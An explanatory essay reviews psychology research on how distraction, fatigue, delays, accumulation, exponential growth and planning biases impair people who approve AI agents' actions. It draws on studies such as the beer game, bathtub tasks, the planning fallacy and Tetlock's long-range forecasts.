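Researchers also dispute what the two-step task measures. A 2026 review by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes arguments that some apparently model-based behaviour could come from a more sophisticated way of learning from rewards, and that some apparently model-free behaviour could be planning based on a wrong idea of the game. People can also plan between choices. Economides and colleagues suggest that their trained players may have worked out the next choice at the end of each round, leaving them less to work out once the numbers appeared.

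Participants also had little money to lose by planning less, because in simulations of the standard task, model-based players earn hardly more than model-free ones. A reviewer responsible for a live database has more reason to resist distraction. The task also measures foresight only one step ahead, with fixed odds that the player can learn, so the experiments don't show how distraction affects foresight over a chain of three or four steps.

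Acute stress may have similar effects, but the experiments conflict. In a companion paper, *Working-Memory Capacity Protects Model-Based Learning from Stress* (2013), Otto and other colleagues put people through a stressful procedure and measured the hormone cortisol in their saliva. People with a stronger stress response relied less on model-based choice, especially if they had low working memory capacity. *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* compared stressed and unstressed people, 52 in all, and found no difference in model-based choice, but the stressed group was quicker to abandon a choice that had just turned out badly.

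*How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making* studied everyday stress in 95 people. Those who reported high stress and also scored low on a test of mental speed made less use of the model. This correlation can't establish that stress was the cause, but it is consistent with the companion paper's finding that people with capacity to spare are less affected. *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making* reports a similar loss when people's thoughts drift, so the distraction doesn't have to be external.

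### Fatigue

The best-known theory of mental fatigue, called ego depletion, holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so effort on one task leaves less for the next. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. If that were right, a randomly chosen person who had just exerted self-control would do worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

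Groups of laboratories then tested the effect with methods and analyses fixed in advance. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Vohs and colleagues (2021), with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found an effect of 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. Dang and colleagues (2021), with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, did detect an effect, but it was only 0.10, which lowers the 67% to about 53%.

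An effect that small would hardly matter when designing a review process. But these experiments tired people with short laboratory tasks, so we can't infer from them what eight hours of approvals would do.

*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the field study most often cited for decision fatigue. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges in Israeli parole hearings. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after a break. The obvious reading is that tired or hungry judges take the easy option and refuse.

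But the cases did not come up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016) then pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases will mostly be refusals, even if the judges have not become harsher. His simulations suggest that such scheduling could account for much of the drop. Fatigue may still play some part, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is a poor estimate of its effect.

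More recent field evidence also counts against a large effect. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (Andersson et al., 2025) examined the decisions of nurses on a medical telephone service, using a preplanned analysis, and did not find the changes that decision fatigue predicts. Even if the original claim about judges were true, it would be risky to apply it to approval prompts, because the easy option for a judge was to refuse parole, whereas a reviewer with a waiting agent usually finds it easier to approve.

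The evidence for the effects of sleep loss is much firmer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 147 cognitive tests from 70 articles. Sleep loss increased lapses in simple attention by about 0.78 standard deviations. Its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Attention also tends to fade during long stretches of monitoring, even in people who have slept.

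Fatigue impairs reasoning less than it impairs noticing a light come on. One plausible explanation is that a reasoning problem is interesting enough to keep a tired person engaged for a few minutes, while a simple attention test is not. A queue of near-identical approval prompts is probably more like the attention test.

### What a reviewer under load loses first

None of these experiments used approval prompts, so these are predictions. A hurried reviewer would probably miss the later consequences first. In the old-orders case, they would still see that the deletion is permanent but would probably not think as far ahead as the nightly job, let alone the finance report. A distracted reviewer would probably tend to repeat the answer that worked on earlier requests and be slow to notice that something has changed. Either could still refuse a command to erase the live database.

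A reviewer who has not slept might miss even that command, because recognizing it still requires reading the request, and lapses of attention are the clearest effect of sleep loss. The same reviewer may then trace the consequences of the next request quite well, which would make the problem hard for others to notice.

To learn how a heavy workload affects its reviewers, a company would therefore have to plant requests like the old-orders deletion and compare the catch rates on busy and quiet days. If it planted only obviously destructive commands, the two rates could match even if busy reviewers had stopped looking beyond the first step.

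## How well do people predict systems with delays, accumulation and growth?

A rested reviewer with no backlog can still misjudge what an action will lead to. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic list of reasons in his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. People often don't know enough, and learning more takes time they need for other things. They also reason badly, most often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Some want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Others feel bound by their values to act in a certain way whatever follows. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the concentration.

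A reviewer could approve the deletion of the old orders for any of the first three reasons. They may not know about the nightly job, may trust deletions because earlier ones went well, or may care only about the full disk. Merton worked from historical cases, where these reasons are hard to tell apart, and he warned that people readily invent a purpose for an action afterwards. Experimenters, by contrast, can set the goal, control what participants know, and calculate what a better decision would have achieved.

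### Running a simulated country

*The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes experiments in which people took charge of a computer-simulated small town, economy or developing country. The idea came from newspaper letters pages. Dörner remarked in an earlier report on the project that most people who write in about complicated political problems think they would do much better if someone let them try.

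Twelve participants each had to improve life for the farmers and herders of Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa. They could drill wells, fertilise fields, buy tractors, improve medical care and hunt pests, and nobody could overrule them. At first, most achieved bigger harvests and fewer deaths. Then the population outgrew the food supply, and famine followed. Participants had tended to treat each problem separately. For example, they could protect the crops by having rodents and monkeys killed. But those animals ate insects, so the insects multiplied. Leopards, which had preyed on the rodents and monkeys, turned to the cattle.

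Lohhausen was a simulated small town with its own watch factory, modeled with more than 2,000 variables. Forty-eight people each served as its mayor for ten simulated years, with control over matters including taxes, housing and the factory. The successful mayors made more decisions, usually several for each goal, because they considered how one part of the town affected another. They asked why things happened and checked their guesses. The weaker mayors seldom checked the effects of their decisions. They switched subjects when one became difficult, or confined themselves to a small one they could manage. Intelligence test scores did not predict who would do well.

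These studies show that capable adults can wreck a system they are trying to help, but we can't infer from them how common this is. Even if all twelve rulers of Tanaland had caused a famine, the failure rate among similar people could be as low as about 74%. The researchers also chose what could go wrong. People who don't look for a hidden limit on food will do badly in a world that has one, but the same decisions might have looked wise in a more forgiving world. The successful mayors' habits may not have caused their success, since a mayor whose town is doing well has more time to ask why. The failures do not seem to be limited to one simulation, though. Dörner and Güss later catalogued errors from three others, which involved a chocolate company, a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel and a series of wildfires.

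These worlds test people's knowledge and their ability to foresee consequences together, which is the main difficulty for a reviewer. A participant who had the monkeys killed may not have known what monkeys eat, or may have known but not worked out what would happen without them. Simpler tasks, in which people have the facts they need, can separate the two.

### Orders that have not arrived yet

The best-known experiment on delays is the beer distribution game. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player receives a delivery, ships what the next player down the chain has ordered, and decides how much to order from the player above. An order takes about two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case the player owes but can't supply costs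 $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players are not allowed to talk.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1989) analysed the results of 11 four-person teams managing a simulated supply chain. Their costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 they would have incurred using a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Swings in orders also grew along the chain. Customers' weekly purchases rose by four cases, but the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, 28 more than at the start.

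Sterman explained the players' choices with a formula:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × orders on the way)

Here α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up at once, and β is the share of undelivered orders that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, so players behaved as if about two-thirds of the beer they had ordered but not yet received did not exist.

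A simplified example shows why counting undelivered orders matters. Suppose a retailer wants to end each week with 12 cases in stock, deliveries take four weeks, and the supplier always has enough beer. Demand has just risen from four cases a week to eight, and four small deliveries are still on their way. Two players each try to make up the whole shortfall every week (α = 1), but one ignores undelivered orders (β = 0) and the other counts them in full (β = 1). Negative stock is beer the retailer owes.

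| Week | Stock, ignoring undelivered orders | New order | Stock, counting undelivered orders | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Both players run out of beer in the fourth week, and neither could have prevented it. The second player places one large order and then waits. The first player sees the stock still falling, orders more each week, and ends up with more than four times as much beer as they wanted. The first player then stops ordering, so their supplier sees demand rise to 24 cases and then fall to zero, even though customer demand stayed the same after week one.

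Most of Sterman's players didn't realise that they had caused the swings. When he asked them to sketch what customers had been buying, they typically drew large rises and falls. People who blame outside events have little reason to change how they order.

Orders still swung when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told all the players how demand would vary and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders. Large orders therefore can't be only a sensible precaution against uncertain demand. Unpredictable teammates can't be the whole explanation either, because Bloomfield, Gino and Kulp (2007) found poor results in a supply chain with only one link. The pattern also resembles real industries, where factory output often fluctuates more than consumers' purchases, as Sterman (2015) notes in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*.

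A reviewer can easily face the same situation. Suppose a website is slow and an AI agent asks to add ten servers, which take half an hour to start. Ten minutes later the site is still slow, and the agent asks for ten more. Each request looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the slow site. After three approvals the company is paying for thirty servers when ten would have been enough.

### Stocks that rise while the inflow falls

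The beer game requires people to handle a delay and keep track of a quantity at the same time. Keeping track of the quantity turns out to be hard by itself. Researchers call anything that builds up or runs down a stock, and the rule for it is short:

stock tomorrow = stock today + inflow − outflow

Suppose an accounts office has 200 unpaid invoices on Monday morning and pays 60 a day.

| Day | Invoices arriving | Invoices paid | Unpaid at the end of the day |
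|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 60 | 240 |
| Tuesday | 90 | 60 | 270 |
| Wednesday | 80 | 60 | 290 |
| Thursday | 70 | 60 | 300 |
| Friday | 60 | 60 | 300 |

Arrivals fall by 40% over the week, yet the pile grows by half. It will shrink only when fewer than 60 invoices arrive in a day. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) points out that the same arithmetic applies to national debt, which keeps rising when the deficit falls, and to greenhouse gases, which keep building up until emissions drop to the rate at which natural processes remove the gases.

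In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to draw how the amount of water in the tub would change. The flows followed simple patterns, but fewer than half of the students answered correctly, according to Cronin and colleagues.

Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students, nearly all from MIT, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store in each of 30 minutes. All of them had studied calculus. About 95% correctly identified when the most people entered and when the most people left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

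Neither question about the number of people in the store needs any arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, at minute 13. The most common wrong answer was minute 8, when the gap between the lines was widest and the store was filling fastest.

In another experiment, 282 students from the same course each saw one of eight patterns of arrivals and departures and drew the number of people in the store. The right shape was drawn by 54% of them, ranging from 83% when the flows were constant to 19% when arrivals followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the arrivals or of the difference between arrivals and departures. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock will look like its flows.

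In these tasks, people have to project how a system will change, with almost nothing to remember and no hidden facts, which makes the results worrying for reviewers. Suppose an agent accurately reports that it has halved the rate at which a program writes log files, and asks to switch off the alert for a full disk. If the program still writes logs faster than the system deletes them, the disk will still fill, only later, but a reviewer could easily conclude from the report that it won't.

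### Growth by doubling

New infections, unlike new invoices in the accounts office, arrive faster as cases accumulate, because every infected person can infect others. If a country has 974 cases and the number doubles every three days, then after 30 days, or ten doublings, it will have 974 × 2¹⁰ = 997,376 cases. Half of them appear in the last three days. After two weeks, there are still fewer than 25,000.

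In a classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach roughly 22,000 if it kept growing at that rate. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct figure, and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

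People seemed to know that the numbers were multiplying, but they used too small a multiplier. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes a model that fitted the answers closely. In this model, people applied a constant growth factor but typically accounted for less than a fifth of the exponent. A person would therefore multiply by about 1.2 each year when the series multiplied by 2.7. Starting from 148, they would predict around 400 after five years. In the same study, showing people more of the series did not help.

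These answers are not necessarily all errors. Five numbers don't determine the sixth, and real pollution can't multiply by 2.7 every year for long, so someone who answered 2,000 may have expected the growth to slow. A fairer test tells people exactly how the quantity will grow. *Intuition and exponential growth* did this with the 974 infections above. When people were told that cases would double every three days, their median answer was 256,000, about a quarter of the true figure.

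In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. Since they were estimating past figures, the result partly reflects how closely they had followed the news. But they overestimated the early numbers, so they weren't simply playing down the disease.

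People also underestimate how much slowing growth helps. If cases doubled every eight days instead of every three, there would be about 13,000 cases after 30 days, about 984,000 fewer. When participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were asked how many cases this would prevent, their median answer was 82,000. Low forecasts don't fully explain this error. In the experiments of *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 76% of one group who saw the doubling times gave an estimate of cases prevented that was smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts.

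A reviewer is likely to see exponential growth early, when the numbers are small. Suppose an agent splits a task between two helpers, and each helper does the same. The first three rounds create 2, 4 and 8 new helpers, which is unlikely to worry a reviewer, but the tenth creates 1,024. Stopping in the third round would prevent nearly all of this growth, but a reviewer who expects steady growth will see little harm in letting the process run a bit longer.

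### Are the graphs or the wording to blame?

Cronin and colleagues tested whether participants understand accumulation and growth but are confused by the way researchers present them, since few people read graphs of shoppers per minute in daily life. They gave each of 271 students one of four versions of a simpler department-store problem, with 12 minutes of data. The share who could say when the store was fullest was 52% with a line graph, 69% with a bar chart, 54% with a table and 47% with plain sentences. Only the bar chart did noticeably better than the line graph, and that difference could be due to chance.

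Other changes did no better:

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| A bathtub or two moving cars in place of the store | No detectable improvement |
| Permission to leave an hour-long session as soon as all answers were right | 16% found the fullest minute on the first try, against 19% without the incentive |
| Telling people which answers were wrong | 15% of those who had missed the fullest minute got it right on their second try |
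| A warm-up in which ten people enter and five leave each minute | Some improvement, but 18 of 37 people got the warm-up wrong |

The errors in the warm-up are the hardest to explain away. The store starts empty and the correct count rises from 5 to 10, 15, 20 and 25, but most of those who got it wrong wrote 5 every time. The wording can't have confused them much, because the question was how many people were in the store each minute. Feedback eventually helped. More than 80% of people found each answer after repeated tries, though some still had not by the end of the hour.

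Some of these tests were too small to rule out a useful improvement. For instance, only 13 people saw the bathtub version. Wording also matters in some of the tasks. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, Jensen (2005) split the bathtub problem and a similar one into parts for first-semester engineering students, and found that many misunderstood some of the questions. Lack of familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to explain the errors. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) found no correlation between people's scores on stock-and-flow problems and the length of their medical education. Introducing a later study of whether features of the graph cause these errors, Gonzalez (2017) called the failure robust and difficult to overcome, but cited Cronin and colleagues for this, so the remark adds no independent evidence.

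With exponential growth, presentation makes a much larger difference. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, some people learned that cases would grow by 26% a day, and others that cases would double every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. The median forecast was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, about 17 times as high. Both were far below the true figure of nearly a million.

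Presenting growth as a decline can also help people predict it. For example, population growth can be presented as a decrease in land per person. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors when the series decreased, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the mathematically correct continuation.

Graphs with a logarithmic scale have a more mixed record. Each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. This should make growth easier to predict, because *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that people extend straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people made some forecasts close to the target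 with a logarithmic scale, and their worst underestimates came with an ordinary one. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people misread the small marks on the logarithmic axis and overestimated future growth, while users of the ordinary scale underestimated it. A company that switched its charts to a logarithmic scale would therefore get better warnings of growth, but its staff would read current figures less accurately.

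People misjudge exponential growth even when the subject is familiar. Savings accounts are a common example of such growth, but most participants in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

Lammers and colleagues had more success by changing how people worked out the answer. In one experiment, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days, and that many people forget this, partly corrected the estimates. In another, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first estimated the number at four points along the way, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as high, as those of people who made only the 15-day forecast. Higher forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, but people usually underestimate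 this kind of growth.

The intermediate estimates split a hard judgement into five easy steps, each of which only required people to double the last number. This works because the participants already knew that the number was doubling and how fast. The rulers of Tanaland were not given a growth rate for the insects, and an approval prompt that describes a single action may not show that the action will repeat.

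## How accurate are forecasts of plans and of distant events, and which way do they err?

Anyone who knows the doubling time can calculate exponential growth, but no such rule gives the outcome of a plan that runs for weeks. Suppose an AI agent asks a reviewer to approve moving a company's customer records to a new system, in twenty steps over six weeks. The reviewer has to forecast whether the steps will all work, how long the move will take and what it will cost. Most of the evidence on forecasting comes from students predicting when they will finish their work and experts predicting political events, and it doesn't test whether people can recognise a bad action on sight.

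### Plans that run late

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people expect their own project to go as planned even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this on 37 psychology students close to finishing their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to finish in 33.9 days but took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer.

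The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even these. Students who predicted a later finish than their classmates did usually finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so someone could have used the estimates to predict the order in which students would finish, but not to plan around the dates.

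Smaller jobs ran late too. In a second study, school assignments took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and jobs such as cleaning a flat took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students were 74% sure, on average, that they would finish their assignment on time, but only 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

To see where the optimism came from, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they made an estimate. Plans for the work made up 71% of the thoughts, possible obstacles 3%, and past problems 1%. When asked, most students could remember finishing a project late, but they saw their own lateness as more of a one-off than a friend's. The think-aloud reports are incomplete, because students rarely mentioned their deadlines, which clearly affected their estimates. But another experiment also suggests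 that people set past cases aside. Students recalled how close to a deadline they usually finished, then immediately predicted when they would finish a short computer assignment. They were still a day too optimistic, about the same as students who had no reminder. The bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how this assignment could be as late as their earlier ones.

In 2003, Lovallo and Kahneman widened the term "planning fallacy" to include underestimating costs and risks and overestimating benefits. Planners of the Sydney Opera House, a famous case, expected in 1957 to finish it in 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. Such projects are weak evidence about psychology, because promoters may deliberately quote low figures to win approval. The student studies avoid that problem, and *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same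 bias, cites similar findings for a wide range of personal and work-related tasks. The size of the error varies a great deal. In the think-aloud study, where most projects were due within about two weeks, students predicted 6.0 days and took 7.1.

### Forecasting for someone else

A reviewer judges a plan that someone else will carry out, and forecasts of other people's plans can err in the opposite direction from forecasts of one's own. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about the people doing the computer assignment, including the deadline and each person's predicted completion date. Some of these observers also saw the person's plans, some saw how promptly the person had finished past work, and some saw both.

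| | People doing the assignment | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average size of the error, in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Share of assignments finished by the predicted time | 29% | 68% |

Observers were about four times as likely as the people doing the assignments to mention something that might go wrong. Observers' forecasts were too pessimistic by more than the other group's were too optimistic, although the difference in the average size of the error could be due to chance. Caution protected observers from unpleasant surprises, but it didn't help them tell which assignments would be late.

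The observers' pessimism may not carry over to other tasks. The people doing the assignment had said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and this time they finished even earlier. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when a task takes longer than similar tasks have in the past. The observers also had no stake in the result, whereas a reviewer who asked for the new customer system wants it to be ready. Discussing the plan with colleagues may not help. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study in which people gave more optimistic time estimates after a group discussion, partly because they had talked about their own and their teammates' skill.

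### Chains of likely steps

Plans also look safer than they are because each step, taken alone, looks likely to work. If each step in the move to the new system has a 95% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 for ten steps
- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for twenty steps

A reviewer could check every step of a twenty-step plan, correctly find each one almost certain to work, and approve the plan even though it will probably fail. For the plan to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%.

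Real plans are often less fragile than this. If every step depends on the same password, the steps will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that they all work could be close to 95%. An agent may also be able to repair failed steps. If it can fix four out of five, each step works 99% of the time and the twenty-step plan succeeds about 82% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to know how likely a step is to fail and what happens if it does.

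Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested how people judge such chains by asking them to choose between bets, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) later described. One bet paid out if a person drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if the person drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, though their chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷), compared with 50% for the single draw. They seemed to judge the chain by the 90% chance of each draw.

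People made the opposite mistake with a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred the simple 50% bet. This error matters when a reviewer approves many small actions. If each approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm in 1,000 independent approvals is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer who judges the total risk by the risk of one approval will greatly underestimate it.

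People can know the odds of each step and still overestimate the chance that all the steps succeed. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people with more experience of the single events gave estimates for the combinations that followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. A reviewer who has learned from long experience how often each kind of step fails may therefore still overestimate a plan's chance of success.

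How people combine probabilities also depends on the problem. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people used different strategies in different situations. The rate of a more extreme error, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, varies even more. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that it appears in 80% or more of judgements about some events and very rarely for others. They attribute the error to random noise in people's estimates. If one event has a 50% chance and both together have a 48% chance, an error of a few points in either estimate can reverse their order.

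How likely people think a plan is to fail also depends on which possible failures are listed. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. With the full diagram, people attributed 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of the causes, including faults in the ignition and the starting system. Going by the first group's answers, "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%, so the second group's estimates left out most of the risk from the missing causes.

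The same effect makes a plan seem more likely to fail when someone spells out the ways it could. This is part of the idea behind premortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and asks why. Listing more risks doesn't always improve the estimate, since a long list of unlikely ones could make a sound plan look reckless. But if the agent's request lists three risks, the reviewer will probably give too little thought to a fourth that it leaves out.

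### Why experience teaches so little

Two biases make it hard for people to get better at judging plans, even after misjudging many. The first, hindsight bias, is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Before US President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of the trips were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

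Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on luck. In a 1988 study by Baron and Hershey, people read about a doctor who decided to perform a heart operation that 8% of patients died from. Those told that the patient lived rated the decision more highly than those told that he died, although both groups knew the same facts about the risk.

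Suppose the finance report fails because a reviewer approved deleting the old orders. In hindsight, the reviewer may sincerely remember having had doubts, and conclude that their foresight is fine and they only need to act on it. If nobody had run the report that month, the same approval would have looked like good judgement. Suppose also that ten reviewers each approve ten actions with a 5% chance of harm. As in the ten-step plan, about six of them will see no harm at all, and outcome bias will lead their managers to think those six chose better than the other four.

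A manager who can't tell what the reviewer knew at the time can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. This justification applies less to Baron and Hershey's participants, who knew the odds. A reviewer can guard against hindsight bias by writing down a probability before the result is known, which also allows the forecast to be scored later.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast it is (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

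Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a reviewer thinks a plan has a 70% chance of finishing on time. If that is right, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

But a low score doesn't necessarily show skill. If one request in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who gives every request a 0% chance of harm scores 0.01 and never identifies a harmful one. Researchers therefore compare forecasters' scores with those of simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change or predicting the average rate for every case.

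### Experts and political events

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock assessed forecasts of political and economic events one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). They also had trouble beating past averages for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Everyone's accuracy fell as the events became more distant. The book is often cited as proof that experts do no better than chance, but Tetlock and colleagues say it did not show this.

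Some people are much better at forecasting than others. The US intelligence community sponsored a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and the researchers who ran one of the teams called its best performers superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most of the questions closed within a year.

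Evidence about longer forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments about them rely on hand-picked examples, with optimists listing old predictions that came true and pessimists listing failures. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and by the time a precise one comes due, nobody may still be collecting the figures needed to check it.

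The 2023 study is a rare exception. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely certain countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. By 2022, researchers could score all the forecasts. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Forecasts | Specialists | Other forecasters | Predicting no change | Giving every case the average rate |
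|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Even 25 years ahead, specialists were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. They had given the countries that did so an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from the other forecasters. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, and by 25 years both groups did only slightly better than forecasts based on the average rate. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors call the specialists' long-range success the surprise finding.

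The result depends on few events and few specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists. The researchers had also picked questions that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success, because borders and nuclear status change slowly. The average-rate rule had an advantage because it used the number of changes that actually occurred, but it gave Sweden the same chance as Pakistan, so an informed person could beat it without foreseeing much. However, forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and more time might have helped them.

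### Which way long-range forecasts err

Forecasts of distant events err in both directions. When forecasting 25 years ahead, people overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points on average and underestimated border changes by about 3. The planning fallacy is therefore a poor guide to whether a political forecast will be too high or too low.

People erred more regularly when they extended a risk over a longer period. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose initial estimate was 10% or more raised it by less than this formula implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. A risk can fall over time, which would justify a smaller increase, but the researchers doubt that this explains their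 results. A reviewer who grants an agent permanent access to a system faces the same calculation, and may accept a risk for a year that they would have accepted only for a week.

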